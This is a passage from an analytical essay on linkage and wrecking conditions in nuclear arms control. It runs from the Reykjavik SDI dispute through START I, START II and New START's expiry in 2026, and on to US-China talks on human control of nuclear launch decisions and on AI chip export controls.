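Gorbachev's position was not entirely clear either. His written text prohibited "the testing in space of all space components" of missile defence. In conversation he insisted that tests stay out of the atmosphere as well, then said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. A ban on space tests is much narrower than confining all work to laboratories, because it would let engineers fire a laser outdoors on the ground. Neither record shows anyone following up on the difference.

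The narrower ban would also have been easier to verify. According to a Soviet transcript held by the National Security Archive (1993), Gorbachev said earlier in the session that the laboratory research he was willing to permit was "impossible to monitor anyway". Each side can, however, use radars and satellites to look for the other's tests in orbit.

Soviet officials began to soften the demand within days. The U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* collects their remarks. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said that Moscow could accept the restrictive interpretation. Roald Sagdeyev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, suggested that some tests could even be held in space, since scientists regard a crewed space station as an orbital laboratory. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow tests in the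 air and at ground ranges, but still not in space.

Gorbachev still wanted to rule out tests in space, which Reagan had refused to do, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far in concluding that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. But the disagreement was now smaller than it had been in Reykjavik, and the Americans did not explore it. When the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, raised the new proposals in November, Shultz refused to discuss what the ABM Treaty allowed. The Iran-Contra scandal then weakened Reagan and removed some of the aides who had supported his plans.

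In early 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed replacing the word with a numerical threshold for each technology, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* between him and Nitze. For lasers, the threshold would be a level of brightness. The two governments could test lasers above it outdoors on the ground but not in space, and could continue research below it. Nitze worked out that they would have to list the technologies, separate continuous lasers from pulsed ones, set a limit for every major component, and agree on what counted as testing a device for missile defence. The ABM Treaty could not settle these questions because it did not define a "component" of a system based on new physical principles. Nitze declined to answer for his government and referred Velikhov to the official negotiators in Geneva.

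Velikhov's brightness limit was better than the "laboratory" limit because two governments can measure brightness more easily than they can agree on what counts as a laboratory. It would still have needed a new threshold whenever engineers found a different way to destroy a missile.

### Untying the intermediate-range missiles

The Soviet package had also included intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could reach targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. According to Reagan, he and Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva in 1985 to seek a separate deal on them. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev tied them to SDI along with the rest of the package.

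In early 1987, American visitors told Soviet officials that the package was blocking progress and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately (National Security Archive, 2019). On 26 February the Politburo debated whether to separate the issues. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, argued that an immediate agreement on medium-range missiles would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defence, according to a record in the National Security Archive. Gorbachev agreed that Moscow needed to repair its image.

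Two days later Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would take medium-range missiles in Europe "out of the block of issues" and sign a separate agreement on them without delay. Under the Reykjavik terms, both sides would remove all these missiles from Europe within five years, the Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Gorbachev left strategic arms in the package. He said an agreement on them should still depend on keeping weapons out of space.

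On 3 March, Reagan welcomed the removal of "a serious obstacle" and credited the firmness of America's allies (Reagan Library, 1987). West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said the Soviet leaders had recognised that they could not link medium-range missiles to the dispute over SDI. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who was generally sceptical of arms control, also called the Soviet offer constructive. But he and Senator Richard Lugar suspected that Moscow also hoped to turn Western Europeans against the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

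Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty eliminated the whole class of missiles worldwide, as the State Department history *Milestones* describes, so neither side kept the 100 warheads that the February offer had allowed. It also provided for intrusive inspections on a larger scale than any earlier treaty between the two countries.

The INF missiles were the easiest part of the package to separate from the condition on SDI because they were the least connected to it. SDI threatened the long-range missiles the Soviet Union would use to retaliate against the United States. Removing medium-range missiles from Europe did not weaken that retaliation, so Moscow lost little protection by giving them up while SDI continued.

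### Did the linkage bring the concessions?

Supporters of SDI interpreted these events differently. Two days after Reykjavik, US National Security Council staff wrote talking points that credited the programme with bringing the Soviets back to the table and called it "the necessary lever" for deep reductions. On this view, Gorbachev made his offers because he wanted to stop SDI, and Washington kept the programme, waited, and later obtained the INF concessions without limiting SDI in return.

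This argument has some merit. Gorbachev made the whole package depend on limits to SDI, and a government does not usually offer to halve its strategic forces in exchange for something it considers unimportant. The INF terms of February 1987 had also taken shape within the package, and separate negotiations might have taken longer to produce them.

But Gorbachev had other reasons for making the offers. His instructions to his staff a week before the summit put the total elimination of nuclear weapons first and built on a disarmament programme he had announced in January 1986. His scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with more warheads and decoys. The talking points came from officials who needed to defend SDI just after the summit had collapsed over it. The Soviet records suggest that fear of SDI added urgency to a policy Gorbachev already wanted, but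 they don't show how much he would have offered without that fear.

Moscow gained less from its own linkage than Washington did. Moscow had got Reagan to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years, but it lost that promise when it refused the rest of his text. The linkage also delayed the INF agreement by at least the four and a half months between the summit and Gorbachev's announcement.

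### START I and the Soviet statement of 1991

In July 1991 the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) without the ban on space weapons that it had demanded in 1987. START I had taken nine years to negotiate and filled more than 600 pages. The text published by Equipo Nizkor mentions the ABM Treaty only in the preamble and makes no provision conditional on it.

Moscow put its condition in a separate statement, made on 13 June at a meeting with the American negotiator Linton Brooks. It declared that START I "may be effective and viable only under conditions of compliance" with the ABM Treaty. It added that the "extraordinary events" entitling a party to leave START I "also include events related to withdrawal by one of the Parties" from the ABM Treaty, or a material breach of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reproduces the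 Soviet statement and the American reply. Washington called the Soviet claim "without legal or military foundation" and maintained that Moscow would have no grounds to leave if the United States exercised its full rights under the ABM Treaty. It also conceded that it "cannot circumscribe" the Soviet right to withdraw if Moscow believed its supreme interests were in danger.

That concession mattered more than the legal argument. START I let each party judge for itself whether extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, so the Soviet Union did not need American agreement to use the clause. Its statement gave advance warning of how it might use that judgement. This was weaker than a termination trigger, since the United States had not accepted it and American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would not automatically end START I. But it was easier to sign, because the Soviet government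 could tell critics at home that it had preserved the link between the two treaties, and the Americans could tell the Senate that they had rejected it.

The Soviet side used the same method for US nuclear cooperation with Britain, warning in a statement of 29 July that it would consider itself entitled to withdraw if the United States changed that cooperation in a way that circumvented the treaty.

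### Russia's conditions on START II

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia would have had to destroy all its SS-18s, the heaviest of these missiles, which the United States had wanted to get rid of for years. To keep up with American forces, Russia would have needed to build large numbers of new single-warhead missiles, which it could hardly afford.

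The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, did not. In September 1997 the two governments tried to make it more acceptable with two sets of agreements, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, has documented. One was a protocol that gave Russia more time to dismantle its missiles. The other clarified how the ABM Treaty applied to defences against shorter-range missiles. The Duma still put off the vote, twice after American air strikes, on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* also cites a Russian concern that NATO might move nuclear weapons closer to Russia's borders.

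The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, with 4 abstentions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000). The ratification law contained several conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* summarises.

- **Article 2** listed events that would give Russia the right to withdraw. One of them, in a translation that Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) prints, was "the United States of America's withdrawal" from the ABM Treaty. Violating that treaty also counted.
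- **Article 4** committed Russia to "take decisions" about START II if the two sides had not completed a START III agreement by the end of 2003.
- **Article 9** kept START II from entering into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty.

Like the Soviet statement of 1991, Article 2 gave Russia a right to leave the treaty but did not oblige it to, though Russia had now written the warning into its own law. Article 9 was much stricter because it applied before the treaty began. Russia would not exchange the documents that bring a treaty into force until the Senate approved a separate set of agreements on missile defence.

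The condition looked very hard to meet from the start. Two days before the Duma voted, Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, predicted that Russia would attach terms of this kind and considered Senate opposition almost certain. There had been no progress by June 2001, and Woolf and Goldman (2001), in *Arms Control after START II*, described the whole US-Russian arms control process as stalled.

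Article 9 was therefore a wrecking condition, but Russia might not have ratified START II without it. The Arms Control Association explains that many Russian politicians disliked the treaty and came to support it only because it might help preserve the ABM Treaty. The condition that kept START II from taking effect had probably also helped to get it through the Duma. Russia had at least accepted the terms it was asking Washington to accept. Putin (2000), in *Statement of the Acting President of the Russian Federation*, welcomed the ratification of START II and the 1997 missile-defence agreements together.

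### The American withdrawal of June 2002

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush said the task was now to "develop and deploy effective defenses against limited missile attacks", according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). On 14 June Russia declared it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

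START II had never entered into force, so Russia had no treaty to withdraw from, though many accounts call this a Russian withdrawal. Russia gave up only a signatory's more limited duty to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose before it takes effect. Article 2, the clause about leaving, mattered little because Article 9 had already kept START II from taking effect. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ensured that Article 9's condition would never be met, since the Senate had no reason to approve agreements clarifying a treaty that the United States had abandoned. A few days later, a US official said that Russia's linkages had made it impossible for START II to take effect. That was accurate but incomplete, because the Senate could have met the condition at any time in the two years before.

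The threat to abandon START II also failed to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. One reason is that the Bush administration placed little value on START II. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, reported at the time that US officials had repeatedly said Russian missiles with multiple warheads would not be a significant threat. Some Russians welcomed the outcome. The nationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky called the day a "holiday" and said that Russia could now do whatever it wanted. The Russian government's reaction was mild, and its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, spoke of minimising the negative consequences. Bellona noted that Russian military experts had regarded START II's limits on land-based missiles as onerous. Russia could now keep multiple-warhead missiles that it would have struggled to pay to replace.

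Russia stayed in START I, however, although it could have cited the American withdrawal, the event named in the 1991 statement, as a reason to leave. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads for each side by the end of 2012. Each would choose its own mix of forces, so Russia could keep its multiple-warhead missiles. Article II of that treaty, in the text carried by Outlook India, confirmed that START I "remains in force in accordance with its terms".

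Russia probably had several reasons for keeping START I. The treaty had been operating since 1994 and, according to a U.S. State Department telegram from the final negotiating session, provided for more than 80 types of notification and twelve kinds of inspection, through which each side learned about the other's forces. Leaving would have ended these, whereas the benefits of START II had never begun. The new American defences were also still unbuilt and, by Bush's description, meant for limited attacks, so they were a distant threat to an arsenal of thousands of warheads. Because the 1991 statement gave Moscow a choice, it could weigh that threat against the value of the inspections when the time came. An automatic trigger would have ended START I in June 2002 even though both governments wanted to keep the treaty, which ran until December 2009.

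## New START: missile defence, China and Ukraine as conditions, 2010 to 2026

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the replacement for START I, in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Both countries met these limits by February 2018. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites without warheads. At the bases, inspectors could count the missiles or bombers and check how many warheads one of them carried, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

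From 2010 to 2026, American and Russian politicians tried to tie New START to missile defence, China's arsenal and the war in Ukraine, none of which it limited. Governments rarely admit that they want an agreement to fail, so their motives are easier to judge from whether they expected a refusal, whether they offered anything in return, and what they did after the other side refused.

### The preamble on missile defence

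The treaty's preamble recognised an "interrelationship between strategic offensive arms and strategic defensive arms". It added that this relationship would matter more as arsenals shrank, and that existing defences did not undermine either side's nuclear forces. The treaty's only limit on missile defence was a ban on converting missile launchers to fire interceptors.

Moscow put its condition in a separate statement, as it had for START I. In the *Statement of the Russian Federation Concerning Missile Defense* (U.S. State Department, 2010), Russia declared that the treaty would be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. It added that a build-up that threatened Russia's nuclear forces would count as one of the "extraordinary events" that entitled a party to withdraw. Washington replied that it intended to keep improving and deploying defences against limited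 attacks.

The 1991 statement had named an event anyone could observe, an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. By 2010 that treaty no longer existed, so Russia referred instead to a level of threat that it would assess itself. "Of course, we ourselves will determine the extent of such influence," the Russian Foreign Ministry said. This gave Moscow more discretion, but Washington could not tell how much missile defence Russia would tolerate.

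Republican senators objected to the combination of preamble and statement. Jon Kyl argued that together they gave Russia powerful leverage over American missile defence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senator Lugar on Amending New START's preamble* (2010). In committee, John Barrasso tried to strike the missile-defence language and lost by about 12 votes to 6. John McCain then proposed the same change on the Senate floor. The Senate rejected it by 59 votes to 37 on 18 December 2010.

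The preamble was not binding, but AFP (2010) reported that changing it would have required renegotiating the treaty and effectively killed it. Crooks and Liars (2010), a partisan blog, called the amendment a "poison pill". It was a wrecking condition because Russia would have had to reopen a finished treaty and give up wording it had wanted.

The votes suggest that the supporters of McCain's amendment had different motives. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so the 37 could have blocked New START if they had all opposed it. Four days later the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, so at least 11 of the 37 did not vote against it. McCain told National Review after the amendment failed that he had not decided how to vote on the treaty.

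Senators could also address the concern without reopening the treaty text or needing Russia's agreement. On 22 December Joseph Lieberman, who had supported McCain's amendment, presented a new one with McCain and Bob Corker. In the Congressional Record (2010), he described it as a unifying answer to Russian misunderstandings about missile defence. The amendment stated the American view that further missile defences would not justify a Russian withdrawal and that the preamble imposed no legal obligation. It also acknowledged, as Washington had in 1991, that the United States could not restrict Russia's sovereign right to leave.

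Some other proposals are harder to explain as attempts to improve the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *42 GOP amendments offered to New START* (2010) lists one that would have kept the treaty from taking effect until Russia withdrew its forces from Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Another would have required Russia to recover anti-aircraft missiles it had delivered to Venezuela. These demands had little to do with strategic weapons, and their sponsors offered Russia nothing in return.

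Russia never withdrew from New START over missile defence, although the United States continued to develop its systems. Russian experts say that Moscow responded by building new weapons that could get past those systems (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025, *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*). Russia's concern was therefore probably genuine, but it could address that concern without giving up the treaty.

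### The demand for China

New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the two presidents could extend it once, by up to five years. Russia was willing to extend it without preconditions, but the first Trump administration wanted China included.

In May 2019 Senators Tom Cotton and John Cornyn and Representative Liz Cheney introduced a bill to withhold money for any extension of New START that left China out. That month Beijing said it would "not take part in any trilateral negotiations on a nuclear disarmament agreement". In September 2019 an article in The New Republic called the idea of including China "nothing more than a poison pill" for New START. It pointed out that the treaty had no mechanism for adding a third country and counted warheads on deployed missiles, while China stored nearly all its warheads separately.

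American allies had similar suspicions. A former senior State Department official told Defense One that the allies worried about "potential poison pills" (*New START Treaty Looks Dead in the Water*, 2020). They feared that Washington would demand China's participation, wait for Beijing to refuse, and use the refusal as a reason to let the treaty expire.

Tim Morrison, a former White House official who oversaw arms control policy, answered the charge. In *Ending China's Arms-Control Free Ride*, he cited a 2019 forecast by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile over the next decade. He argued that arms control should limit threats to the United States and that waiting until China had 800 or 1,500 warheads would be too late. He added that Trump could still extend New START quickly, without new negotiations. He told Defense One that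 negotiation meant getting the other side to give up something it wanted to keep.

The administration's terms changed several times over the following year.

| Date | American position |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Before any talk of extension, Russia must bring China to the table |
| June 2020 | Extension is possible with progress towards a three-way agreement that covers all warheads and has strong verification |
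| By September 2020 | A framework with Russia would come first, and China could join later |
| By October 2020 | A short extension is possible if Russia accepts a framework that will later include China and changes to New START's verification |
| February 2021 | Under Joe Biden, the United States and Russia extend the treaty for five years without China |

The case that the administration wanted to wreck the extension rests mainly on its early demand that China be included. Washington knew that China had refused, and it was asking Russia to deliver a concession that only Beijing could make. *Unattainable Conditions for New START Extension?*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, said that the administration still had no visible proposal for a three-way treaty more than a year after first calling for China's inclusion. It also argued that no ceiling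 would be acceptable to all three countries, because China's arsenal was so much smaller than the other two.

The later positions look more like bargaining. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*, describe how the administration softened its demand for China's immediate participation. But Defense One reported that Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, warned that Washington might ask for more if Moscow did not accept its terms by November. A negotiator might make that threat whether he expected to gain from pressure or was content to let the treaty expire.

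Another possible motive was domestic. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that recent American administrations have often proposed terms they knew China would reject, because making such proposals helped them win money for new weapons.

Morrison was right about the underlying threat. China's estimated stockpile roughly doubled between 2020 and January 2026. But that didn't make the condition a sensible way to address it. Letting New START expire in 2021 would have freed Russia from its limits without placing any on China. Extending the treaty kept Russia's limits in place and left Washington free to seek talks with Beijing.

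### Russia's suspension and the war in Ukraine

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not allow American inspectors into its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

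During much of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow had kept nuclear arms control separate from their other disputes, but both now gave up that practice. The United States had already suspended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia, which last met in January 2022, the month before the invasion of Ukraine. Moscow then argued that it could not cooperate on arms control with a country it considered openly hostile. In 2023 Russia made its participation in New START depend on American conduct in the Ukraine war, much as a Republican senator had tried in 2010 to make the treaty depend on Russia's conduct in Georgia.

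Washington considered the suspension a violation because the treaty had no provision for it, while Moscow justified it under the general law of treaties, as Fella and colleagues explain. The United States then suspended its own verification measures. Both countries apparently continued to observe the main limits, but this became harder to verify. An American compliance report said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

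Putin probably did not intend to destroy the treaty, since he could have withdrawn from it. Suspension let him keep American inspectors out while the United States went on observing a limit that benefited Russia. If he hoped to win concessions on Ukraine, he had little success. He may also have had a real security concern, because a country at war has reason to keep its enemy's main supporters away from its nuclear bases.

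If Russia had offered some other form of verification, that would have been good evidence for that last explanation. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) proposes monitoring that does not require foreign inspectors on site. Russia could have offered something similar, or resumed exchanging data about its forces, without admitting American inspectors to its bases. It did neither, which suggests that the suspension was also meant as a political signal or that Moscow valued secrecy for its own sake.

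### The one-year offer and the end of the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty could not be extended again, so the two presidents would have had to make a new commitment. Putin's offer did not restore inspections, and it brought back the old condition on missile defence. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026), the United States would have to avoid steps that upset the balance of deterrence, in particular a build-up of its missile defences.

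Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", but Washington did not formally respond. American specialists disagreed about the offer. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators for New START, said in Foreign Policy for America's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026) that Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles. She preferred to keep Russia limited for another year while the United States prepared for China's build-up. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, objected that Russia had violated the treaty for years and was now offering limits that nobody could inspect.

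Gottemoeller's argument is stronger for a single year than for a long treaty. Adding enough warheads to change the balance takes time, and satellites would still show new missiles and submarines, though not extra warheads on existing missiles. The United States could also have prepared to add warheads of its own in case Russia cheated.

The administration had a different objection, which was that the treaty left out China. On 4 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile, according to Kimball's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026). Negotiators who were in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war in Ukraine also discussed the treaty's future. Axios reported that they had considered observing the limits informally for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman,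 Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal. New START expired on 5 February, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026).

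Because Washington gave China as its main reason, it never tested how firmly Russia held to its missile-defence condition. The Trump administration was planning Golden Dome, so a strict ban on expanding missile defences would probably have prevented a deal. But Moscow had accepted a vaguer version of the condition since 2010. Washington could have proposed keeping the warhead limits and exchanging data for a year, while each side restated its position on missile defence. A Russian refusal would have shown that the condition mattered more to Moscow than the limits.

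The American demand for China is similarly hard to interpret. Mike Albertson, deputy director of a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writes that making arms control depend on China's participation "likely means the effort is dead at the start". In *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (2026), he asks what Washington wants China to do and what it would give in return. A treaty that let China build up to the American level would not solve the problem of facing two large nuclear rivals, and China would want major concessions for stopping its build-up now. He argues that without answers to those questions, it is hard to tell an ambitious opening position from a poison pill, whether intended or not. By December 2026, negotiations had not begun with either Russia or China.

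### Proposals for a successor

Most proposals for what should follow New START would preserve part of it. Albertson would begin with a few measures that Washington and Moscow could agree on quickly: advance notice of missile launches, a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring, a shorter list of notifications, and an exchange of data twice a year. The two governments could later negotiate a treaty using New START as a starting point. China would join last, after the other powers had offered it reasons to do so and shown that they would discuss its concerns.

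In a second paper, *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (2026), Albertson argues that a new treaty between the United States and Russia should focus on inspections and information rather than numerical limits. This is almost the opposite of Putin's offer, which kept the limits without the inspections. Such a treaty would let the United States respond to China's build-up without breaking a ceiling agreed with Russia, but it would not stop the United States or Russia from adding warheads.

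The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) instead proposes that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Washington and Moscow negotiate a replacement for New START. Including France and Britain would meet a long-standing Russian demand. But a freeze would stop China's build-up halfway and lock in its numerical inferiority, so Beijing would probably want something else in return.

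Perkovich suggests that the United States could offer China talks on exchanging limits on missile interceptors for limits on nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. Washington would then be asking China for restraint while offering restraint in a technology that China fears, an offer it did not make in 2020.

*Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (2026), by Rodgers and Horschig, proposes a ban on nuclear weapons in space, more openness about nuclear testing, and a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Rodgers and Horschig expect the AI ban to be an "easy win" because several nuclear powers already say that people will keep control. Russia has resisted such a commitment, arguing that nobody could verify it. Rodgers and Horschig think traditional negotiated reductions are unlikely to return, and they do not make warhead limits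 depend on the AI ban. Russia could therefore refuse the ban without blocking a warhead agreement, but the proposal offers it no nuclear concession for accepting.

An exchange like the one Perkovich describes could in principle also cover AI. He argues that future agreements should limit technologies that threaten a country's ability to retaliate, provided the other side can monitor them with enough confidence. Software for finding submarines or mobile missiles would be hard to monitor. Cyber weapons raise a similar problem. Perkovich thinks limits on them could not be verified, and he would settle for promises not to use them against particular targets.

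## The United States and China, 2023 to 2025: human control and chip controls

By the end of 2025, the only agreement between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons was a promise about how they would use the technology, the kind of commitment Perkovich would settle for with cyber weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made that promise in November 2024. Their governments had held two sets of official talks in the preceding year, with little result. China broke off the talks on nuclear weapons over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the talks on AI ran into a dispute over American controls on chip exports.

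### Sullivan's speech of June 2023

AI entered this diplomacy as one of several proposed steps. On 2 June 2023 Jake Sullivan offered Russia and China arms control talks "without preconditions". His speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (2023), mentions AI in a passage on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), not in the passage on talks with China. Sullivan wanted all five to start by notifying each other of missile launches, which could build momentum for other steps, such as crisis hotlines, openness about nuclear budgets and keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons.

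Press coverage made the AI item sound more advanced than it was. The Deccan Herald reported that the White House was attempting a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human. Sullivan had only named an area where the five "could take further steps" and gave no draft text.

The idea had started inside the US government two years earlier. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials asked why anyone would do such a thing. The commitment still went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, partly because the officials drafting it were more concerned with other issues. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

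Sullivan also objected to linkage, complaining that Beijing would not "compartmentalize strategic stability from broader issues in the relationship". Yet he said in the same speech that the limits Washington could accept with Russia after 2026 would depend on the size of China's build-up. That link was still between nuclear arsenals, while Beijing would soon link arms control to a less closely related issue.

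### The arms control consultations and Taiwan

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years, according to Kuramitsu (2023) in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in outer space. A senior US official said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". The two sides set no date for another round.

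The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists subjects ranging from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to biological weapons and outer space, but not AI. Nine days after the consultations, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to continue talking about arms control. They also agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI in a separate dialogue.

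The second round of arms control talks never took place. On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off" discussing a new round because American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). In *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, Liang (2024) treats the announcement as confirming that Beijing had rejected an American offer of further talks.

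This was a wrecking condition, since Beijing could hardly have expected Washington to stop arming Taiwan for the sake of talks that had produced so little. It is less clear whether Taiwan was the real reason for the breakdown. China had shown little interest in a second round before July. In April the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) described Stewart's team as still working to "jump-start" consultations. Xinhua's *China: US responsible for breakdown in arms control consultations* (2024) reports that Lin was answering a question about American accusations that China refused to engage. If Beijing did not want to discuss its arsenal, Taiwan could have been a convenient explanation.

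On the other hand, Beijing's anger over Taiwan extended beyond arms control. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that China had also snubbed the US defence secretary over the island around that time. Both explanations may be true. China did not value the talks much, so it lost very little by giving them up in protest.

### The Geneva talks on AI

The United States and China met in Geneva for the AI dialogue on 14 May 2024, two months before China suspended the arms control consultations. Neither government was aiming for an agreement, and Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said to expect no "deliverables".

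The main dispute was over chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. These controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers, so they already limit frontier AI, but the United States does not accept the same limit for itself.

The two governments' accounts of the meeting mostly overlap. In *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson called the meeting "candid and constructive". She said the delegations exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Her statement does not mention chips. The Chinese account, published on a government website as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), also reports an exchange on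 risks and governance. It adds that the Chinese side stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in its translation of the Foreign Ministry's readout, rendered this as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure".

Analysts describe a less productive meeting. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who were "motivated to lift export controls". In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also says that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly say that the talks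 drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched.

The official lists of participants do not fully fit this account. Yang Tao, a diplomat, led the Chinese delegation, but it included representatives of the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a subject neither government mentioned.

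China protested against the export controls in Geneva and probably hoped for relief in exchange for cooperation. But neither government's official account describes a precondition, meaning a Chinese refusal to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. Both governments reported that they had discussed AI risks and how to manage them. Such summaries are often polite, so the Chinese delegation may have said very little about safety. Even so, they are better evidence that China spent much of the meeting objecting to the controls than that it formally refused to discuss safety.

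Trading chips for safety commitments would have been hard to arrange even with goodwill. China could have abandoned its commitments at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the United States could not have taken back chips already running in Chinese data centres. China had its own reason for distrust, because promising restraint without relief from the chip controls would have added a second limit on its AI industry while leaving American companies free.

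The same problem would arise if Washington asked China to accept limits on frontier AI as part of a nuclear deal. Beijing would very likely ask for chips in return, and the negotiators would then have to settle three subjects instead of two.

The demand may be losing importance, however. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Fudan University analysts point to a conflicting American remark that the subject "did come up". MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the change partly to China's push for self-sufficiency, which has made relief less urgent. China has even restricted imports of some American chips.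 If it can make enough of its own chips, export controls will give Washington less leverage.

### The human-control pledge of November 2024

Biden last met Xi as US president in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, he and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Kimball (2026) reproduces the wording in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

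The two presidents did not sign anything. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the outcome an agreement. He considered getting the same sentence into both readouts a win by the standards of US-China arms control.

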